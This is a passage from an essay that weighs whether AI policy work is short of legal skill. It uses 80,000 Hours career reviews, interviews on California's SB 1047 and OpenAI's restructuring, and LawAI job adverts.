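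Lawyers can also influence companies by designing contracts. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford for AI developers to promise in advance to share extreme profits. The promise would apply only if a company's profits passed a set share of the world's economic output, and the company would give away a larger share of its profits as they rose. To make the promise binding, a lawyer would have to settle what counts as profit, who could sue if the company didn't pay, and what would happen if it moved the business into a new firm.

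The Windfall Clause is interesting legal research, but it isn't evidence that many jobs of this kind exist. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which published it, in April 2024. The law school review describes Cullen O'Keefe, the lawyer who led the project, as an OpenAI employee, but he has since moved to LawAI.

### Think tanks, nonprofits and universities

Law-focused think tanks let people work on legal questions without having clients. 80,000 Hours names Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which both work on technology policy, and its newer lists also include LawAI. A JD can be an advantage over a master's degree at some think tanks.

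LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* is a good example of the work. It examines the duty to report serious incidents under the EU's main AI law. A narrow reading of the definition might leave out cybersecurity breaches, in which case companies would not have to report them under this duty. LawAI argued for including them because the duty is meant to narrow the gap between what companies and regulators know about risks, and EU courts consider a law's purpose and context as well as its wording.

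80,000 Hours says several experts have warned that much AI governance research may prove useless. It gave the same warning in 2023. Results take a long time to appear, and even when a policy passes, it's usually hard to tell whether a particular paper helped. One expert interviewed for the 80,000 Hours advocacy review would rather see a newcomer meet 50 people in Washington than write 50 pages. Legal research may be somewhat more useful than average when it answers a question that a regulator or court will have to decide anyway, but even a careful paper may be useless if it is about a bill that never passes.

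80,000 Hours' advice on universities has become more cautious. The law school review suggests that legal academics could propose new ways to regulate AI or set out the legal basis for an agency's powers. In 2023, 80,000 Hours was less inclined to recommend an ordinary academic career to people who only hoped to do important AI research one day, because universities have their own priorities. It was keener on tenured professors moving into the subject. A university job is probably worth taking for a new law graduate only if their supervisor already works on these questions.

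Nonprofits also need in-house lawyers, who may do little AI law. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, published a job advert, *General Counsel*, with duties that included visas, lobbying rules, corporate governance and tax. This work can help a good organisation grow and avoid trouble, but it might disappoint a lawyer who wants to write AI policy. Some advocacy groups combine in-house legal work and policy work in one job. 80,000 Hours describes a "general counsel and policy advisor" who handles the group's own compliance and also drafts bills.

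### Litigation

Most of the lawsuits in the law school review are not about AI. Richman Law & Policy and Legal Impact for Chickens sue over the treatment of animals, and LawAI was exploring lawsuits to reduce the risk of engineered pandemics. The only AI example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that can write rules and bring cases to make lenders more open about how they use AI. The bureau now looks like a poor choice for a new lawyer, because in February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop almost all work, and the Trump administration then tried to dismiss most of its staff.

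In the 2026 advocacy review, 80,000 Hours recommends Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that brings cases about AI safety and runs a legal defence fund for whistleblowers. The nonprofit also files amicus briefs, which are arguments submitted to a court by someone who isn't a party to the case. Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group, filed one warning that OpenAI's restructuring would weaken oversight of the company.

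Lawsuits are of limited use for preventing a catastrophe. To sue in a US federal court, someone generally has to show an injury that has already happened or is about to happen, and a possible disaster years away rarely qualifies. That may be why the AI examples involve lending, whistleblowers and corporate structure. Losing a badly chosen case may also set a precedent that makes later cases harder to win. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that, in advocacy, one poorly run meeting with lawmakers can damage the credibility of other groups.

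### Lawyers outside the United States

80,000 Hours offers very little advice to lawyers outside the US. Its law school review mentions the LLM degree but doesn't discuss legal jobs in other countries. It also mentions working for the United Nations or the European Union, but its example is David Beasley, an American who ran the UN's World Food Programme after serving as governor of South Carolina.

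The citizenship requirement is the biggest obstacle to a US government career for foreign lawyers, and a Master of Laws (LLM) doesn't remove it. 80,000 Hours says most federal jobs require citizenship, although many think tanks hire foreigners and some congressional jobs are open to permanent residents. Research is easier to do from abroad. 80,000 Hours' job board page for the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) has listed research posts there as remote and global. 80,000 Hours also recommends the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises the British government, and the UK AI Security Institute, but it doesn't explain what a lawyer would do at either.

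A barrister with more than ten years in litigation and human rights offers a much wider set of ideas in *What lawyers can do for AI safety* (2026). Lawyers anywhere can check how their country's rules on negligence, product liability and employment would apply to AI, or adapt international proposals to local law. They can also design ways to monitor companies and collect evidence, or campaign for people's right to know when they are talking to an AI. The barrister thinks middle-sized countries could have a major role in human rights law.

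The list is not ranked by importance, and also includes copyright, court backlogs and environmental issues. A British or Australian lawyer could use it to find useful work, but would have to decide alone which problems matter most. 80,000 Hours is much more willing to make that judgement, but has so far done so mainly for Americans.

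## Whether AI policy is short of legal skill

A field can be short of a skill in three senses. People with the skill may be scarce, so employers have more jobs than qualified applicants. The skill may be a bottleneck, meaning its shortage limits progress more than anything else does. Or one more person with the skill might make a large difference. These often occur together, but not always. If an AI bill has no chance of passing, hiring more people who can draft one won't help much, however rare they are. And if a bill needs only one good drafter, a second may add little.

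In its 2026 review of technical governance, 80,000 Hours calls people with quantitative backgrounds "badly undersupplied" in policy work and says there are far more jobs than people qualified to fill them. It adds that even a bachelor's degree in computer science is often highly valued in Washington. It doesn't make a similar claim about lawyers in any of its 2026 reviews of policy work.

The evidence for the technical shortage is conversations with experts and a few examples, with no figures on vacancies or applicants. The main example is export controls, where Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the limits. In a more recent case, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close a loophole that let companies use controlled chips through the cloud. 80,000 Hours presents export controls as a reason to hire technical people, but the cloud loophole is at least as much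 a legal problem as a technical one. A company that rents time on a chip in another country never takes delivery of it, so someone has to work out whether an export law covers the arrangement, and rewrite the law if it doesn't.

In its review of US government work, 80,000 Hours says, without giving a source, that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. Implementation here includes drafting, getting the details right and handling politics between agencies. Only the drafting is clearly a job for lawyers, and Congress already has the Offices of the Legislative Counsel for that. 80,000 Hours' main example of a policy that fell short is the US response to the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mostly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. This shows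 that passing a law isn't enough, but better drafting wouldn't have helped much if the laws were aimed at the wrong drug.

In its review of policy research, 80,000 Hours lists administrative law alongside economic policy and biosecurity as useful expertise, but calls prior research experience the most important qualification. Knowledge can be useful without being scarce, so this is weak evidence on whether AI policy is short of legal skill.

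None of these reviews ranks legal skill against other skills or cites a survey of employers, and none of the ten items that 80,000 Hours had tagged "Law" in September 2025 is a skills survey. 80,000 Hours hasn't inferred from the claim that drafting is a bottleneck that AI policy needs more lawyers. Its podcast interviews about two legal disputes are a better test of that inference, because lawyers were closely involved in both disputes.

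### Drafting California's SB 1047

Nathan Calvin, who helped write California's AI bill SB 1047, spoke to 80,000 Hours in August 2024, less than two weeks before the deadline for the final votes. State senator Scott Wiener had first published a statement of what he wanted the bill to do, then looked for organisations to turn it into detailed legislation. Calvin's employer and two other advocacy groups took on the work.

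By August the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, undergo an annual audit and take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If a developer had broken the rules and its model had caused such harm, the state attorney general could have sued the developer.

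"Reasonable care" comes from the law of negligence, which lets people sue over harm caused by carelessness. Calvin said the drafters reused the term partly to remind companies of a duty they already had. Many people in the industry seemed to think that nobody could sue them over software. Some had drawn the wrong lesson from Section 230, a US law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Others relied on the disclaimers in open-source licences, but a disclaimer binds only the person who accepts the licence, so anyone else who is harmed can still sue.

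This was more moderate than strict liability, which would have made developers pay for harm however careful they had been. But "reasonable" is vague, and Calvin accepted that people would have to work out over time how much testing was enough. A lawyer would recognise this trade-off and know that courts have many past negligence cases to draw on.

The drafters made the opposite choice on size and set a fixed threshold. Calvin compared it to a speed limit, which is somewhat arbitrary but lets drivers know whether they are breaking the law. If the bill had instead covered any model that was dangerous overall, a startup wouldn't have known whether the law applied to it. Wiener added the $100 million figure partly in response to complaints about startups. The bill also had a threshold for computing power, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which the drafters took from President Biden's executive order.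 It was meant to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Choosing that number took technical knowledge, and Calvin conceded that the bill would do little if better algorithms suddenly made dangerous models cheap to train.

Legal knowledge also helped answer the objection that AI companies would leave California. The bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Calvin pointed to Proposition 12, a California ballot measure that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small cages, including pigs raised in other states. The pork industry sued, and the Supreme Court sided with California. Calvin concluded that a state's power over AI companies comes mostly from the size of its market. Some provisions are exceptions, such as whistleblower protections, which cover only employees who work in the state.

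The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. Calvin had defended that choice a month earlier. The governor disagreed with the policy, so more careful wording wouldn't have resolved his objection.

The amendments also suggest that drafting wasn't the bottleneck. If it had been, they should have won over more opponents. Wiener removed a penalty for perjury, which critics said would send startup founders to prison, and dropped plans for a new state regulator. But Calvin said that the opposition got louder even as the bill changed to address its concerns. He thought some opponents cared less about the details than about stopping this kind of regulation from spreading to other states.

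Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year later. It left out the general duty of reasonable care and the liability for catastrophic harm, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. The legal work on SB 1047 probably wasn't wasted. Calvin had argued that taking a bill through the legislature improves its language and builds a coalition for later, and noted that Wiener had needed at least three attempts to pass a simple bill about car break-ins. But SB 53 seems to have passed mainly because it required less of the companies.

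Calvin also urged more people to work on AI policy in the states, including states without a large AI industry. He had spent a year working in the US Senate and found much more opportunity to change policy at state level. 80,000 Hours agrees that state jobs are less competitive than federal ones. This is the closest any of these interviews comes to career advice, and Calvin addressed it to anyone interested in policy, not to lawyers in particular.

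### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

Legal skill made a more obvious difference in the dispute over OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit with the legal purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and later set up a for-profit business under its control. In December 2024, it proposed to turn the business into a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance a public mission against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder and funded causes such as health care and education.

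Outsiders usually have little say in how a company reorganises, but state attorneys general hold charities to their purpose, because charities have no shareholders to do so. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and had most of its assets in California, so officials in both states had a say in its reorganisation. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, explained their role to 80,000 Hours in November 2024. By then, Delaware had already sent OpenAI a list of questions.

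Chan Loui thought the nonprofit needed its own lawyers in the negotiation, and preferably its own valuation experts. The nonprofit had reported only about $19 million in assets for 2022, while investors valued the business at more than $150 billion. The exact wording of its purpose also mattered. 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, from February 2025, argued that OpenAI seemed to be confusing its purpose of benefiting humanity with building AGI. If building AGI were the purpose, giving up control to attract investors would be much easier to justify.

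In April 2025, critics of the plan, including three Nobel Prize winners, signed an open letter to the two attorneys general. Its four main drafters included Calvin and Tyler Whitmer, a former partner at a large litigation firm who had founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. A few weeks later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would "retain control" after all.

In 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*, Whitmer explained why OpenAI's announcement that its nonprofit would keep control might mean very little. Under the existing structure, the nonprofit could directly order the business not to release an unsafe model. Under the new one, it might only choose the directors, who would have to weigh the mission against profit regardless of who appointed them. The attorneys general would have no direct oversight of the new company.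 If it neglected its mission, only its shareholders could sue, and no reported lawsuit of that kind had succeeded in more than ten years. Even a successful lawsuit might come years after the release of a dangerous model. Few people without legal training would have spotted these problems in the announcement.

Chan Loui was more optimistic. In 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, she said the nonprofit could control the decisions that mattered without a majority of the shares, through extra voting rights or a contract that let it veto unsafe projects. She said "good lawyering" would be very important because the documents had to make clear which rights investors didn't have. Lawyers would also have to work with AI experts to define the nonprofit's powers, she said, and she couldn't do it herself without a lot of help.

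The attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October 2025, with about 20 conditions. Whitmer went through them in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an episode recorded the following month. The mission now takes legal priority over profit on questions of safety and security, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can block a model's release. The nonprofit has special shares that let it appoint the company's directors, as well as a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. The attorneys general get regular meetings and 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight.

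The nonprofit lost its exclusive claim on any AGI that OpenAI develops, and Microsoft can now sell that AGI independently until 2032. Whitmer called the result a bad deal compared with what OpenAI should have been, though much better than the December proposal. The result also went further than Chan Loui had expected a year earlier. She had thought a court might order more compensation for the nonprofit but wouldn't insist on keeping the structure.

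It is hard to say how much of this was due to the outside lawyers, and Whitmer doubted that anyone would ever know. The word "primacy", which his group had used in its letters, appears in one of the agreements even though it isn't a standard legal term, which is a small sign of their influence. But months before the April letter, Delaware's attorney general had told a court that she was watching the restructuring. Both offices also have their own lawyers and can demand documents that outsiders never see.

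Whitmer described his coalition as "adjunct helpers" to the attorneys general's staff. He thought one of its main contributions was explaining how ordinary corporate governance questions look if OpenAI builds AGI. This suggests that the officials needed people who understood both AI and the law more than they needed extra lawyers.

The legal skill involved was also very specialised. Whitmer, an experienced litigator, told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't a corporate lawyer and that there were probably many ways to write the mission into the new company's founding documents. Chan Loui said California had to approve the change in advance, while Whitmer thought neither state had to, although either could sue afterwards. A recent graduate with a general interest in AI law would have struggled to add much.

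Calvin's part in both disputes could mean that very few people can do this work, or that a few people are enough. Better drafting might have helped another Californian bill, which would have blocked OpenAI's conversion but failed in 2025. Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, said that it maybe wasn't very well drafted, but he didn't go into detail, and the bill may have failed for other reasons.

### What employers are looking for

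Job adverts are more direct evidence of demand. LawAI advertised two kinds of research job in 2026.

| | Research Fellow | Research Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Permanent | One year |
| Salary, including senior posts | $100,000–$154,000 | $100,000–$175,000 |
| Application deadline | January 30, 2026 | April 26, 2026 |
| Experience | Strong record of research or similar achievements; work on AI preferred | Varied, with mentoring for newcomers |

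LawAI wanted both its fellows and its scholars to have a legal background, and expected the best candidates to have a JD, another relevant graduate degree or a foreign equivalent. In both adverts, it offered more than the listed salary to people with exceptional qualifications. Its examples in the advert for fellows were more than a decade of working in federal agencies, advising Congress on technology policy, doing academic research in administrative law, or drafting model legislation.

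LawAI may be willing to pay extra because such people are hard to find or because they have well-paid alternatives. Either way, the offer is consistent with the OpenAI case, where the most useful lawyers had years of experience in a particular area. It is less encouraging for people who have just finished law school.

The one-year posts are better news for newcomers. LawAI says it designed them to prepare people for later work in AI law and policy, and that it will adjust the mentoring to each person's experience. It probably wouldn't spend money on this if it thought the field already had enough trained people. LawAI also pays $5,000 to people who refer a successful candidate, which suggests it doesn't expect to find everyone it wants through adverts alone.

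The case against a general shortage is still fairly strong. LawAI is a single think tank, and its adverts don't list the number of places or applicants. Its selection process includes interviews and a two-hour work test, plus a paid trial of at least a day for the permanent jobs. LawAI calls the process for those jobs unusually demanding, so it presumably expects enough good applicants to be choosy. The number of posts may also depend more on funding than on the supply of lawyers. If so, more qualified applicants would mainly increase competition for the same jobs.

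The pay is good for a think tank but well below what the largest American law firms offer new graduates. Employers facing a serious shortage normally raise salaries, but governments and charities often can't match private salaries even when they badly need staff, so the gap doesn't rule out a shortage of legal skill. 80,000 Hours says that technical people also earn much less in policy than in industry, and it still considers them scarce.

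The barrister's post on what lawyers can do for AI safety lists many useful tasks, but most aren't advertised jobs, and a lawyer who wanted to do them full-time would often have to find funding first. This could be a gap in the field, but it's a shortage of funded positions, and perhaps of people willing to create them, rather than of legal skill.

American law schools produce more than 35,000 graduates a year, and lawyers are already common in Washington. People who can explain how an AI model works are much rarer there, which may be why 80,000 Hours reports a shortage of technical people and not of lawyers. A lawyer who has spent ten years on export controls or charity law and also learns about AI probably has a rare combination of skills. A new graduate who has taken a course in AI law will have far more competition.
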